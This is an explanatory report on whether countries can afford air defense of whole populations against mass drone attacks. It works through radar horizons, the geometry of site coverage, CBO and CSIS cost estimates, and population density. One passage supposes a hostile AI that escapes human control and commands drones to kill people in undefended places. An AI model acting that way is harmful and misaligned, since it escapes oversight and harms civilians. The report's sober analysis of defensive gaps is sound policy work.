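# Defending whole populations against mass drone attack

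## What air defenses protect and what they leave open

Air defense means finding hostile aircraft, missiles and drones and stopping them before they do damage. Its tools range from fighter jets and ground-launched missiles to guns and radio jammers. A missile, shell or drone fired to bring down an attacker is called an interceptor. Air defense also includes measures that shoot nothing down, such as warning sirens, shelters, netting and thicker walls, which militaries call passive defense. For most of the twentieth century, air defenses had to stop bombers and, later, ballistic missiles. These were expensive, so enemies had limited numbers and used them on targets worth the expense. Drones are cheap enough that a military can now launch hundreds in a single night, at almost any target.

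### One interception from start to finish

Every interception follows the same steps. The U.S. Army (2020) lists six in its field manual for air defense units: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. American fighter crews followed them one night in April 2024, when Iran launched a large salvo of drones and missiles at Israel and the crews intercepted drones over the desert between the two countries. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* describes that night, drawing on interviews with Americans who took part.

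Surveillance means watching a stretch of sky before anything appears in it, which requires a sensor in the right place. The American planners had to guess the drones' routes, so they drew three corridors and put four jets in each. They were mostly right, although by the end of the night drones were also coming over Saudi Arabia and the Mediterranean. Detection happens when a sensor registers an object that merits a closer look. The jets' radars steered their beams by computer, which let them sweep a wide area quickly. Older radars, which swing mechanically, search a much narrower area.

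Tracking means recording the object's successive positions. Identification means determining what it is and whose it is. This was difficult over the desert because a drone flying at the speed of a fast car can look like one on radar. Crews with about 20 contacts on their screens checked a moving map to see whether a contact was on a road, then looked for headlights with an infrared camera.

Next, defenders have to work out where the object is heading, when it will get there and which weapon is best placed to stop it, and someone with the authority has to approve the shot. This step needs communications and legal permission as much as hardware. Inside the United States, coordinating with local, state and federal agencies can delay it unless commanders plan for that, according to the U.S. Air Force doctrine advisory *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025).

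Engagement requires an interceptor within range and enough time to use it. No interceptor hits every time, so crews often fire two. If each has an independent 70 percent chance of a hit, firing two together stops 91 percent of drones and uses two interceptors per drone. A crew that fires one, looks, and fires again only after a miss also stops 91 percent, but uses an average of 1.3 interceptors per drone. This requires time for the last step, assessment, in which a sensor stays on the target while the crew checks whether it is down. Under a heavy enough attack, the Army's gunners may skip the check and move directly to the next target.

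### An air base, a city, a country

Point defense protects one site or a small cluster of sites, and the standard example is an air base. Nineteen countries use Patriot, an American ground-launched missile system, mainly for point defense, the Hindustan Times reported in August 2026. An air base suits point defense because it has a fence, a commander and important assets within a few square kilometers, so defenders know where an attack on it must end up. Even so, the U.S. Air Force advises commanders of its dispersed units not to assume that the other services will protect them, or that this protection will be enough.

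Area defense is meant to protect everything inside a wide region, using fighters, long-range missiles and networks of radars on the ground and in the air. A modest example is Washington and its surroundings, where the U.S. Army keeps air defense units to protect what it calls the National Capital Region. Ordinary homes there get some protection even though no one chose to defend them individually. How much they get depends on the threat, because a site's engagement radius, the distance within which it can shoot down a given target, is long for a jet at altitude and much shorter for something flying just above the rooftops. A system that provides area defense against bombers may therefore provide only a few separate point defenses against drones, with gaps between them.

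Population defense aims to protect everyone in a country, wherever they live. In the United States, it would give a farmhouse in Nebraska the same cover as a house in Washington. One American system, the ground-based interceptors that guard against intercontinental ballistic missiles, does aim at something like nationwide cover. A few sites can serve a continent because the missiles arc through space, where distant radars can follow them. Distant radars cannot follow a drone flying at treetop height.

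### How a place gets onto the list

Commanders rank places to decide what to protect. Army planners collect nominations and score each place on criticality (how much the mission depends on it), vulnerability (how easily an attack would damage it and how long repair or replacement would take), and threat (how likely the enemy is to attack it, with what, and in what quantity). Planners use the scores to draw up a critical asset list. They then assign the available units to places on the list, and the places that receive cover make up the defended asset list. The commander also sets a level of protection for each critical asset. For ballistic missile defense, the levels run from 0, which means no active defense and an accepted risk, to 4, which means nearly leak-proof. The Army states that there will be more critical assets than its units can defend, so many of them go without cover.

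Homes, schools, markets and roads mostly drop out before that. A village school, for example, ranks low on all three questions: losing it would not stop a campaign, there are thousands more like it, and an enemy trying to win a war has little reason to fire a missile at it. A city can be listed as a single entry, alongside seaports and air bases, and civil authorities can nominate a government quarter or a historic site. But a list that included every school would be no use for setting priorities. This method leaves most of the country as soft targets, meaning people and places with no air defense within reach and no physical hardening.

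The threat score depends on a guess about what the enemy wants, and that guess is usually decent in the wars the method was built for.

### Two kinds of drone

A one-way attack drone flies hundreds of kilometers or more and destroys itself on its target. The best known is the Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia also launches in large salvos. The ones Iran sent toward Israel in 2024 had to fly roughly a thousand kilometers. The Shahed flies about as fast as a fast-driven car, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. It typically cruises at around 1,000 feet (300 meters) to save fuel and drops below 100 feet near defenses. A Kuwaiti colonel quoted in the Hindustan Times compared its price to a used car's, and the newspaper's comparison with missile prices implies tens of thousands of dollars at most.

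A short-range drone is small, usually flown by an operator nearby, and can travel up to some tens of kilometers. The smallest class in the U.S. Army manual is generally hand-launched and normally flies below 1,200 feet and under 100 knots, about 185 kilometers an hour. A short-range drone can cost a few hundred dollars. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, the air defense officer Peter Mitchell mentions $500 in passing as a round number, not as the result of a market survey.

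The two classes of drone fly at similar speeds and heights and differ mainly in range. A Shahed usually has to cross a border and then a lot of country, which gives defenders time and several chances to stop it. A short-range drone can take off a few streets from its target, so defenders may have little time to respond.

### Low, slow, cheap and many

Air forces built most of their radars and missiles to stop jets and other missiles, and drones are difficult for that equipment in several ways.

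Drones flying low can hide from ground-based radar because the curve of the Earth blocks the beam beyond the radar horizon, which is closer for lower targets. Over flat ground, a radar on a ten-meter mast can in principle detect a jet flying at 10,000 meters from about 400 kilometers away, but a drone at 30 meters from only about 35 kilometers. Hills or buildings reduce that distance further.

Drones are also hard to detect because they fly slowly. Radar operators filter out slow objects because otherwise their screens fill with traffic. British crews flying in April 2024 could set that filter to zero, but then their radars picked up everything that moved against the desert, and they had to rely on American jets to locate the drones. This happened over flat, almost empty terrain, where detection is easier. In September 2025, when 19 Russian-made drones crossed into Poland, Dutch fighters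 reportedly shot down three, though that count doesn't show how many the pilots tried to hit. Small drones are even harder to detect. Forecast International's *The Pentagon's New C-UAS Handbook* (2026), a trade-press summary of official American guidance, reports that no single detection method is sufficient and that several have to work together.

The drones' slowness does give defenders more time. A drone flying at the speed of a fast car takes ten minutes or more to cover 35 kilometers. In April 2024, American pilots could let some drones pass, attack the ones in front of them, then turn around and catch up with the others. The extra time helps only if a fighter or some other weapon is nearby.

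The most advanced Patriot interceptor costs $4 million to $5 million, about the price of a hundred Shahed drones by the Hindustan Times's estimate, and defenders typically fire at least two at an incoming missile. The drones' low price matters mostly because attackers can buy enough of them to overwhelm a defense that works well against one drone at a time.

### Leakage and saturation

Leakage is the share of attacking drones that get through. If 100 drones attack and the defense intercepts 90, leakage is 10 percent. That would be a good result by professional standards; the U.S. Army gives "less than 10-percent leakage" as an example of a design goal. Mitchell notes in his Modern War Institute essay that no system stops everything, and he uses Iran's October 2024 attack on Israel to show what 10 percent leakage can mean. Iran fired 200 ballistic missiles, and a handful reached their targets.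 If 10 percent had, twenty 750-kilogram warheads would have exploded in crowded cities.

The 90 percent interception rate holds only while the defense can engage every incoming drone, so more than 100 of 1,000 drones could get through. A saturation attack sends more drones to one place at one time than the defense there can engage, and every drone beyond that limit gets through. Suppose the defenders have interceptors and time for only 60 of the same 100 drones. They stop 90 percent of those 60, or 54, and the other 46 get through. Leakage rises from 10 percent to 46 percent, even though the interceptors perform as well as before.

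Real defenses can run out of ready missiles quickly. The ground launcher at one small American garrison in Syria held two missiles, and its operator had to fire both at a single target to have a good chance of a hit. Reloading took about 45 minutes, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, so the launcher would have been empty if a second drone had arrived in that time. On the night of the Iranian salvo, the twelve jets in the three corridors carried a total of 88 missiles against more than 200 targets, and they fired them all within 20 minutes. The defense held because other jets were on alert to take over, and because Israel had its own fighters, helicopters and ground-based missiles behind them.

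### The attacker that goes around

Leakage and saturation describe places that have defenses. Where there are none, leakage is 100 percent, and one drone is enough to saturate.

So high interception rates at defended places are not enough to tell whether a country's people are safe. Judging whether a country can protect everyone from drones launched in large numbers also requires knowing how the cost of defense grows with territory and population, and how much progress the countries that have tried had made by late 2026.

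What air defenses protect depends heavily on what the attacker wants. Most human attackers want to disable something in particular, such as an airfield or a power grid, and defenders can put their batteries there. Mitchell argues that much of the value of long-range air defense comes from deterring attacks. That is right for a warship or an air base, but deterrence works less well for a population. An attacker that only wants to kill people can avoid a defended city and send the same drones to the next town. Analysts call this target substitution, and it means that a battery can work as designed while the number of deaths in the country stays roughly the same.

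An attacker that strikes only undefended targets is hard to defend against. It never faces the interceptors, and the ranking behind the defended asset list doesn't help, because the attacker would choose the places that scored lowest. Armies that bomb cities behave somewhat like this, but they usually still care which city they hit and what happens to them afterward. A hostile AI (an AI system acting against humanity outside any human's control, assumed here to command drones) might care about neither. Against such an attacker, defended places matter mainly for the number of people living in them.

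## How the cost of coverage grows with territory

An attacker can go around air defenses only where there are gaps. A country could close every gap by placing enough air defense sites that each point in its territory lies within the engagement radius of at least one. Simple geometry gives the smallest number of sites needed.

### Covering a country with circles

Picture each site as the center of a circle whose radius, r, is the engagement radius. Circles that only touch leave gaps between them, so neighboring circles have to overlap. The layout that wastes least puts the sites in a honeycomb, where each one covers a hexagonal cell whose six corners lie on its circle. The hexagon consists of six equilateral triangles with sides of length r. Each triangle has an area of (√3/4) r², so the cell has an area of (3√3/2) r², or about 2.6 r². Mathematicians have proved that no other layout covers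 a large area with fewer circles of the same size. The minimum number of sites, N, for a country of area A is therefore:

N = A / (2.6 r²)

Here is what that gives for Israel, Ukraine and the contiguous United States, meaning the 48 states without Alaska and Hawaii.

| Engagement radius | Area of one cell | Israel (22,000 km²) | Ukraine (604,000 km²) | Contiguous United States (8.08 million km²) |
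|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 65 km² | 340 | 9,300 | 124,000 |
| 10 km | 260 km² | 85 | 2,300 | 31,000 |
| 40 km | 4,160 km² | 5 | 145 | 1,900 |

An antiaircraft gun has a range of roughly five kilometers. A ground-based missile battery can engage a low-flying drone only out to about forty kilometers, because its radar can't detect one much farther away.

The number of sites needed grows in proportion to the area defended. Ukraine is 27 times as large as Israel, so it needs 27 times as many sites of the same radius. Radius has a stronger effect, because the number of sites falls with the square of the radius. A site that reaches 40 km covers as much area as 64 sites that reach 5 km, so on geometry alone it is worth buying at up to 64 times the price.

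Gapless coverage also gives defenders more than one chance to hit a drone on a long flight. A drone flying a straight line of length L over a fully covered country passes within reach of about 0.77 L/r sites. With 5 km sites, a drone crossing 500 km of Ukraine would come within reach of nearly 80, and at 180 km/h it would spend about two and a half minutes in range of each. If each site had only a 5 percent chance of hitting it, and the chances were independent, about 2 percent of drones would get through. At 1 percent per site, a little under half would. So against Shaheds a country could probably tolerate weak sites, or even some holes, far from the border. Defenders get few of these extra chances to protect people who live close to the border, and almost none to protect people near the launch point of a short-range drone.

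### From a site count to a budget

These counts are minimums, and every territory would need more sites in practice. Israel would need several more than five long-range sites, because it is so narrow that much of each circle would fall on the sea or on its neighbors. Hills, woods and buildings shorten the radius. In the minimum layout, most points have only one site within reach, so a breakdown or an empty launcher leaves a gap in coverage. Covering every point twice takes roughly twice as many sites.

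Coverage is also shaped like a dome, so the area covered shrinks with altitude. A handheld jammer that reaches 500 meters loses more than a third of its area against a drone flying at 300 meters, but a gun that reaches 5 km loses almost none.

Defenses also need crews and replacement equipment. *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a July 2026 paper from the U.S. Congressional Budget Office (CBO), estimates the cost of defending a 5-by-5-mile military base against small drones. The base covers 65 km², which happens to be the area of one 5 km cell in the table. The fullest version of the defense has four radars, twelve systems that detect and jam drones' radio links, four launchers for missiles or interceptor drones, sixteen handheld jammers, and a command system to connect them. It costs about $74 million to buy and install and $5 million a year to support, and the equipment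 lasts four or five years.

The $5 million excludes the cost of operators because CBO expected the military to use troops it already has. If the Army added a company for the purpose, 66 soldiers would cover three shifts, at $6.6 million a year per site.

CBO treats the cost as linear, so defending 100 bases costs 100 times as much as defending one. Each site faces a local threat and gets no help from the others, and CBO doesn't expect bulk buying to lower prices much. Equipping all 824 installations in the federal database would therefore cost about $61 billion.

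CBO's estimates cover only military bases, but they allow a rough extension to a whole country. Under ideal conditions, one set of equipment protects 557 square miles (about 1,440 km²), an area that extends well beyond the base. At that rate, 5,600 sets would cover the contiguous United States if their areas fitted together without overlapping. Buying them would cost a little over $400 billion, and they would need replacing at least three times in 20 years. Support would add $28 billion a year, and crews, some 370,000 soldiers, would add $37 billion a year. The total over 20 years is roughly $3 trillion. This assumes more coverage than the equipment could provide in practice, since hills and trees would cut its range and the protected areas would have to overlap. CBO also warns that a large enough attack could overwhelm the full package even at a single base.

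### How far a radar can see

The two longest radii in the table depend on radar, and the range of a ground radar against low targets depends mostly on height. Put a radar at height h above a smooth Earth of radius R. Its line of sight touches the ground at some distance d and then runs off into the sky. The Earth's center, the radar and the touching point form a right triangle, so (R + h)² = R² + d², and because h is tiny compared with R, d is very nearly √(2Rh). A target in the air has a horizon of its own, and the radar can see it when the two horizons meet, so the two distances add up. The atmosphere also bends radar waves slightly downward, which engineers allow for by making the Earth's radius a third larger than it is. With distance in kilometers and heights in meters, this gives the radar horizon:

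d = 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here h₁ is the height of the radar and h₂ is the height of the target. A drone at 30 meters contributes 23 km, and a radar on a ten-meter mast contributes 13 km.

In *“Homeland Cruise Missile Defense” Panel 1*, the transcript of a 2022 event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, the Air Force officer Matthew Strohmeyer says a ground radar can detect low-flying cruise missiles only out to about 40 km, whatever its power. The radar horizon formula gives 39 km for a radar at ground level and a target at 300 feet (91 meters). Wes Rumbaugh, who did the budget analysis, put the cost of running one long-range missile site that depends on such a radar at $20 million a year, the higher of the Congressional Budget Office's estimates. At that price, covering the contiguous United States with about 1,900 sites, each with a 40 km radius,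 would cost about $39 billion a year, not including the purchase of launchers.

Raising the radar lowers that cost. If the missile can fly 100 km and take its guidance from a radar on an aircraft, the engagement radius is 100 km, the country needs about 310 sites, and upkeep falls to around $6 billion a year, plus the cost of the aircraft.

Sensors and shooters scale differently because raising a sensor extends its range. That range grows roughly with the square root of the sensor's height, so the area it watches grows roughly in proportion to height. A radar aircraft at 30,000 feet has a horizon of over 430 km against a target at 300 feet. By the covering formula, 17 such aircraft on station could in principle watch the whole contiguous United States, and two could watch Ukraine. The aircraft would give gun crews earlier warning but wouldn't extend a gun's 5 km reach, so Ukraine would still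 need 9,300 guns.

The horizon sets only a radar's maximum range. The radar also needs enough power to detect the target, and the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a target that reflects one-sixteenth as much energy is detectable at only half the distance. Strohmeyer gave this need for power as the main drawback of putting one big radar high up. For small drones, power limits the range well before the horizon does. In its 2026 study, CBO assumes a radar range of a little over 6 miles (about 10 km), well inside the horizon of any rooftop. Radars with that range would need the same spacing as the 10 km sites in the table, so covering the contiguous United States would take 31,000 of them.

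### A radar fence around the United States

In February 2021 CBO estimated the cost of a nationwide defense against cruise missiles, which are low-flying, jet-powered and pilotless. Its designs put the radars around the country's edge so that they didn't have to watch every square kilometer. Breaking Defense's *Costs Of Cruise Missile Defense May Top Benefits, Suggests CBO* (2021) reports how many posts an unbroken perimeter would need to detect a missile flying at 300 feet, for each kind of radar. A post is a place where one radar must be working at all times. The horizons in the table come from the formula above.

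| Radar platform | Height | Horizon against a target at 300 feet | Posts | Equipment to keep them filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground sites | 700 feet, including terrain | 100 km | 150 | 150 radars |
| Tethered balloons | 10,000 feet | 267 km | 50 | 75 balloon systems |
| Radar aircraft | 30,000 feet | 433 km | 31 | 124 aircraft |
| High-altitude drones | 60,000 feet | 597 km | 23 | 64 drones |

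The fifth option was 78 satellites in orbit about 600 miles up.

In all four rows, the horizon multiplied by the number of posts is between 13,000 and 15,000 km. Because a perimeter is a line, halving the radar's range doubles the number of posts, whereas covering an area would take four times as many. A perimeter also grows more slowly than the land inside it, so a country with four times the area of another and the same shape has only twice the border. For a large country, a fence is therefore much cheaper than covering the whole area, provided the drones come from outside.

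The last column shows how much it takes to keep a post filled. A radar aircraft has to land, refuel and be repaired, and its crew has to sleep, so CBO allowed four aircraft for every one on station. Steve Armstrong, a strategy official at NORAD, the U.S.-Canadian command that watches North American airspace, called the cost of round-the-clock patrol flights prohibitive, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Balloons stay up longer but can break loose. In 2015 the U.S. Army tethered one above the Maryland coast to watch the approaches to Washington. Less than a year into a three-year test, it broke free and drifted into Pennsylvania.

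A fence only detects, so CBO's designs also used long-range missiles on the ground and fighter jets on alert at airfields around the country to shoot down targets. The system would cost between $75 billion and $465 billion over 20 years. According to the summary of CBO's *National Cruise Missile Defense*, the lowest-cost designs, at $75 billion to $180 billion, already defend the whole contiguous United States, with regional or local defenses for Alaska, Hawaii and the territories costing extra. This does not fit Breaking Defense's explanation that the wide range reflects a choice between protecting selected facilities and protecting the entire country.

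The summary doesn't describe the design behind the top figure. Tom Karako, who directs missile defense research at CSIS, said in 2021 that CBO had estimated the cost of covering the country with ground radars and point defenses. That may be the design, since the covering formula requires many more units when each has a short range. But his colleague Rumbaugh later described CBO's designs as relying on aircraft and satellites, so this is uncertain. According to Breaking Defense, the most expensive design costs $97 billion to acquire. At least $368 billion of the $465 billion must therefore be for operating the system and replacing what wears out.

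CBO left lasers, other directed-energy weapons and infrared sensors out of its study because their range was probably too short for defending a wide area. The covering formula supports this, since lasers with a radius of 5 km would need 124,000 crews even if the lasers were free. But many affordable weapons against drones, such as guns and jammers, also have short ranges. The $75 billion floor is therefore the cost of a system without most of the cheap weapons that a drone defense would use.

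CBO also doubted that the defense would work as designed. Crews would have minutes to tell a missile from the thousands of civilian aircraft in American airspace, and an enemy could saturate the defenses at one location. Sherman (2021), in *CBO says homeland cruise missile defense system 'feasible but expensive'*, adds that an attacker launching near the coast or the land border could defeat the defense.

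### Defending a few areas well

CSIS answered in July 2022 with a much cheaper design. In *North America Is a Region, Too*, Karako, Strohmeyer and colleagues (2022) set out to show that homeland defense against cruise missiles need not cost half a trillion dollars. They put the cost of buying and operating their design over two decades at $32.7 billion, Defense One (2022) reported.

The plan saves money mainly by leaving most of the country undefended. Ten over-the-horizon radars, which bounce signals off the upper atmosphere and can detect aircraft thousands of kilometers away, would give early warning from all sides. Existing air traffic and weather radars would help track incoming threats. Defenders would shoot them down mainly within what the plan calls prioritized area defenses, large regions around clusters of important places. Each would cover about 200,000 km² with 19 radar towers,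 48 medium-range interceptors spread over four locations, and eight long-range interceptors near the center. Fighters and radar aircraft would move to wherever the risk seemed highest.

The plan has five such regions, which would initially cover about a million square kilometers, an eighth of the contiguous United States. A later phase would enlarge several of them. Karako told the CSIS audience that trying to defend everything would be foolhardy, and that population centers "may not necessarily be the most significant target" in a non-nuclear attack. He is probably right about an enemy trying to stop the United States from sending forces overseas. But this also means that the design shouldn't be taken as a cheap way to protect people. Those who live inside the five regions would be well protected because they live near something the plan is meant to defend.

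The $32.7 billion covers buying the equipment, $500 million for making the systems work together, buying the Washington area's planned balloon radar a second time after ten years, and upkeep. Because the regions come into service in stages, equipment that arrives in year eight needs only about twelve years of upkeep within the total. Rumbaugh said that the finished system would cost about $1.2 billion a year to sustain, or $24.5 billion over a full 20 years, the period CBO used. He left out high-power microwave weapons because they were still prototypes, and he assumed that existing cellphone towers could hold some of the radars. The cost would rise if the Pentagon had to build those towers. The comparison with CBO's floor of $75 billion therefore makes his system look somewhat cheaper than it is, but his main explanation for the gap is still sound. The size of the defended area determines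 how many radars and launchers a design needs, and CBO's designs also keep expensive aircraft in the air all day, every day.

Extending the CSIS approach to everyone in the contiguous United States would take 50 regions, ten times as many as the plan has, since a region with a radius of 250 km covers a cell of about 162,000 km². Ten times the plan's full price would be $327 billion. That overstates the cost, because nobody would need to buy ten times as many long-range warning radars, but it suggests that a thick defense of the whole country would cost much more than CBO's cheapest designs.

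Tower coverage is a fair test of whether a design for cruise missile defense would also catch drones. To cover 200,000 km² with 19 towers, each must detect targets out to about 64 km. For a missile at 300 feet, the tower needs to be only 35 meters tall, which is why cellphone towers look suitable. The same tower can detect a Shahed that has dropped to 100 feet only out to 47 km, so the region would need about 35 towers. The design could absorb this increase because towers are among its cheaper parts, but Rumbaugh's radar budget could not.

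### The $1.2 trillion estimate

CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (May 2026) estimates that a national missile shield would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, the largest figure in the American debate. President Trump ordered such a shield, which the Pentagon calls Golden Dome, in January 2025. The Pentagon hadn't released its design, so CBO estimated the cost of its own design that would meet the order's requirements.

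According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, $743 billion of the total pays for 7,800 satellites carrying interceptors. These would hit long-range missiles in the first minutes after launch, but they could not stop a drone at treetop height. The satellites have to orbit so low that the thin air drags them down within about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years takes about 30,000 satellites. At any moment nearly all of them are over the wrong part of the world, and the whole constellation could engage ten missiles at once.

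That leaves about $450 billion for everything else. The part closest to air defense is a layer of 35 regional sectors. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, each would have radars and three kinds of ground-launched interceptor: Patriot, the Navy's SM-6, and THAAD, which stops ballistic missiles near the end of their flight. CBO chose 35 sectors so that the whole country, including Alaska and Hawaii, would have some coverage in the last phase of a missile's flight.

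Thirty-five sites can provide area defense of a whole continent against ballistic missiles. If the continent were divided evenly, each sector would have to cover about 280,000 km², out to a distance of some 330 km. A ground radar can cover only about 5,000 km² against a low-flying drone, less than 2 percent of that area. If each sector kept its launchers and radars together in one place, the 35 sectors would therefore be 35 point defenses against drones. The budget also includes about $90 billion for satellites to detect and track missiles, including one type, still in development, that would follow aircraft from orbit. If these satellites could follow something as small and slow as a drone, and pass on a track good enough to fire on, the Patriots and SM-6s could hit drones well beyond the horizon of their own radars.

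The Pentagon estimates that Golden Dome will cost about $185 billion, and the program's director, General Michael Guetlein, says outside estimates rest on wrong assumptions about a largely classified design. He may be right about the satellites, but that makes little difference for drones, because even CBO's far more expensive version would leave most of the country uncovered at low altitude.

### From cruise missiles to drones

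Drones can fly as low as cruise missiles or lower, so radars need the same elevated posts, placed closer together. Identifying drones is no easier, because light aircraft, birds and hobby drones also fly near the ground. In 2021 CBO found that running a cruise missile defense can cost several times as much as buying it, and the same should be true of any system that needs crews around the clock.

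Shahed drones fly slowly enough that defenders have time to move toward them. In the CSIS design, a cruise missile takes less than 20 minutes to fly the 250 km from the edge of a region to its center, and defenders have almost 15 of those minutes to decide whether to shoot. A drone at 180 km/h takes over 80 minutes. A helicopter flying at 250 km/h can cover 125 km in half an hour, so with half an hour's warning and a steady track it has, in effect, an engagement radius of 125 km. By the covering formula, 15 helicopter bases could then reach every point in Ukraine, compared with 9,300 gun sites. This is the strongest reason to think that population defense against Shaheds might be affordable, but it depends on the sensors, because a helicopter crew that loses the track is unlikely to find the drone. It also works best against small numbers, because each crew can chase only a few drones before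 it runs short of time, fuel or ammunition. In a mass attack, the defense is limited by how many shooters a country has and where it sends them.

In 2021 CBO questioned whether anyone would choose expensive cruise missiles when cheaper and more damaging alternatives existed, and whether a nationwide defense would be proportionate to the risk. Its reassurance about cost does not apply to drones. The CSIS design follows CBO's logic. Its five regions initially hold 280 interceptors, a plausible number against a raid by a few bombers, but a salvo the size of Iran's in April 2024 would use up most of them in one night. A country that buys drones by the thousand could send the same number the following night, and at Patriot prices the defender would struggle to refill its launchers as quickly.

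Almost none of the work on cruise missile defense applies to short-range drones. A perimeter defense doesn't catch a drone launched inside it, and a radar aircraft's long horizon is little help when its radar can barely detect the drone. Jammers, the cheapest part of CBO's base defense after the handheld devices, don't stop drones that fly themselves or are controlled through a fiber-optic cable, and CBO notes that both kinds are already flying in Ukraine. Defenders are left with sites a few kilometers apart, each with its own crew, so the cost rises linearly with the area covered. They could cut that cost sharply by skipping land where nobody lives.

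## How many people city defenses would cover

Leaving empty land undefended would greatly reduce the area to cover, because most land is empty or nearly so. The OECD's *A new perspective on urbanisation* uses data from the European Union's Joint Research Centre that combine satellite images with censuses. In 2015, cities occupied 0.5 percent of the world's land and housed 48 percent of its people. Towns and suburbs occupied another 1 percent and housed about 28 percent. Defenses over 1.5 percent of the land could therefore, in principle, have covered about three quarters of humanity.

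### The coverage curve

A curve can show how concentrated a country's population is. The country is divided into squares one kilometer on a side, which are ranked from most to least crowded, and the cumulative share of people is plotted against the cumulative share of land. The curve rises steeply and then flattens, whereas an evenly spread population would give a straight diagonal. In 2015, the most crowded 0.5 percent of the world's land held 48 percent of its people, and the most crowded 1.5 percent held 76 percent. The other 24 percent were spread over the remaining land.

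The steepness of the curve determines the price of protecting one more person. A defensive site costs the same to run whether a million people live under it or ten. If it costs c dollars a year and covers an area a, and ρ people live on each square kilometer, then:

cost per person = c / (a × ρ)

A value for c can be estimated from CBO's full defense for a military base, which costs about $26 million a year, including support, a crew, and the cost of equipment spread over five years. For the area, this estimate uses the 260 km² cell of a site with a 10 km radius, rather than the much larger area that CBO's equipment covers under ideal conditions.

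With those numbers, the yearly cost per person is about $100,000 divided by the number of people per square kilometer. That is $44 at the density of the New York urban area (2,300 people per km²), about $340 in sparse suburbs (300 per km²), and $100,000 at one person per km².

### What counts as urban

Official figures for how many people live in cities depend on how statisticians define a city. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Urban Areas Facts* counts 265.1 million Americans, 80.0 percent of the population, in 2,611 urban areas. The Bureau defines those areas mainly by housing density. According to a summary by the Wisconsin Department of Administration, it starts from a block with at least 1,275 homes per square mile, adds nearby blocks with at least 425, and then adds blocks near these that have at least 200. An urban area must contain at least 2,000 homes or 5,000 people.

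*World Urbanization Prospects 2025*, a United Nations report (UN DESA, 2025), explains the international method, which counts people on a grid of one-kilometer squares. A city is a cluster of squares with at least 1,500 people each and 50,000 in total. Towns and semi-dense areas need at least 300 people per square and 5,000 in total, and everything else is rural. By this method, about a third of Americans live in cities and 40 percent in towns, or about 73 percent in total. The Census figure is higher largely because its threshold of 200 homes per square mile equals fewer than 200 people per square kilometer, so it includes suburbs that the grid method counts as rural.

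In 2025, 45 percent of the world's people lived in cities, 36 percent in towns and 19 percent in rural areas, according to UN DESA. These shares come from a newer edition of the data than the OECD's, so they shouldn't be paired with the land shares for 2015. Countries differ a lot. In Israel, 70 percent of people live in cities and at least another 20 percent in towns. In the European Union, about 71 percent lived in cities, towns and suburbs in 2021. In France and Poland, the rural share is the largest of the three.

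The rural counts are also disputed. Láng-Ritter and colleagues (2025) claimed that all global population grids badly undercount rural people. They checked areas that dams later flooded and found that the grids showed almost nobody where people had once lived. UN DESA replies in its *World Urbanization Prospects 2025 Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that the grids by design put nobody on land that is under water today, so the test proves nothing about dry land. That objection to the test seems right, but UN DESA is defending its own data, and its main report concedes that the method may put too many people in built-up places where the countryside is sparsely settled. If it does, city defenses would cover fewer people than the curve suggests.

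### The United States, step by step

According to Census figures, the ten largest urban areas in the United States hold 78.4 million people, 23.6 percent of the population, on 50,000 km². All 2,611 urban areas together hold 80 percent of the population. If they average 1,000 people per km², which is a little below the median for big urban areas, they occupy about 265,000 km², or 3.3 percent of the contiguous United States.

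A smooth curve through those two points puts half the population on roughly 140,000 km². New Geography's *2020 Urban Areas and Data Announced (United States)* counts 83 urban areas with more than 500,000 people, and about the 70 largest of them together cover that much land.

Data are sparser outside urban areas. The estimate below assumes that three quarters of rural Americans live on the more settled third of rural land, which is consistent with the rural East being more densely settled than the Great Plains or the desert West. It also assumes that each urban area has one site, plus one more for each 260 km² of its land.

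| People covered | People added | Land they live on | Sites added | Yearly cost of those sites | Yearly cost per person added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50% | 166 million | 140,000 km² | 610 | $16 billion | $100 |
| From 50% to 80% | 99 million | 125,000 km² | 3,000 | $80 billion | $800 |
| From 80% to 95% | 50 million | 2.6 million km² | 7,400 | $195 billion | $3,900 |
| Last 5% | 17 million | 5.2 million km² | 20,000 | $530 billion | $32,000 |

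Covering 80 percent of Americans takes about 12 percent of the sites needed to cover everyone. Protecting the last person costs over 300 times as much as protecting the first, and nearly two thirds of the total cost goes to the last 17 million people. The difference comes from the density term in the formula, since a site covers about 800 people on the emptiest land and more than a quarter of a million in the large urban areas.

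Defending small urban areas costs eight times as much per person as defending large ones. There are about 2,500 small areas, averaging 39,000 people on 49 km². For a site at the center of a town that size, four fifths of the area within reach is surrounding fields. Some neighboring towns could share a site, so 3,000 sites is probably too many.

Covering the fields isn't entirely wasted, because people live there too. The estimate subtracts this land from the area that the 7,400 rural sites have to cover but still counts the people living on it in the 80-to-95 percent row, which understates that row's cost per person. The assumption about how closely rural people live together affects the cost more. If three quarters of them lived on a quarter of the rural land, the row's cost per person would fall to about $2,600 a year. If they were spread over half the land, it would rise to about $6,600.

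The $100 per person for the large urban areas is a minimum, because it assumes one set of equipment per circle, which a mass attack would overwhelm. It also reflects the low density of American cities. According to UN DESA, 21 of the 50 least dense cities with at least a million people are in the United States. Mumbai has 27,000 people per km², so the same site there would cover seven million people at under $4 each.

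The number of separate places to defend matters as well as density. Defending Tokyo, Osaka and Nagoya well would cover 44 percent of Japan's population. In the United States, a national average hides large differences between states in how much land is urban. New Geography reports that 22 percent of Delaware is urban, but less than 1 percent of Nebraska.

### Debris from interceptions

A drone shot down over a city still falls on it. If a Shahed flying at 300 meters and 180 km/h loses its lift at once, it hits the ground about eight seconds later, at most 400 meters farther on. Its engine and remaining fuel come down with it, and the warhead may still explode. Interceptors that miss also fall to the ground.

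It is hard to establish how many people the wreckage of intercepted drones kills. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) attributes 177 deaths and 1,108 injuries in October 2026 to long-range missiles and drones. Its summary sorts casualties by weapon, so the total presumably includes people killed by wreckage as well as by direct hits.

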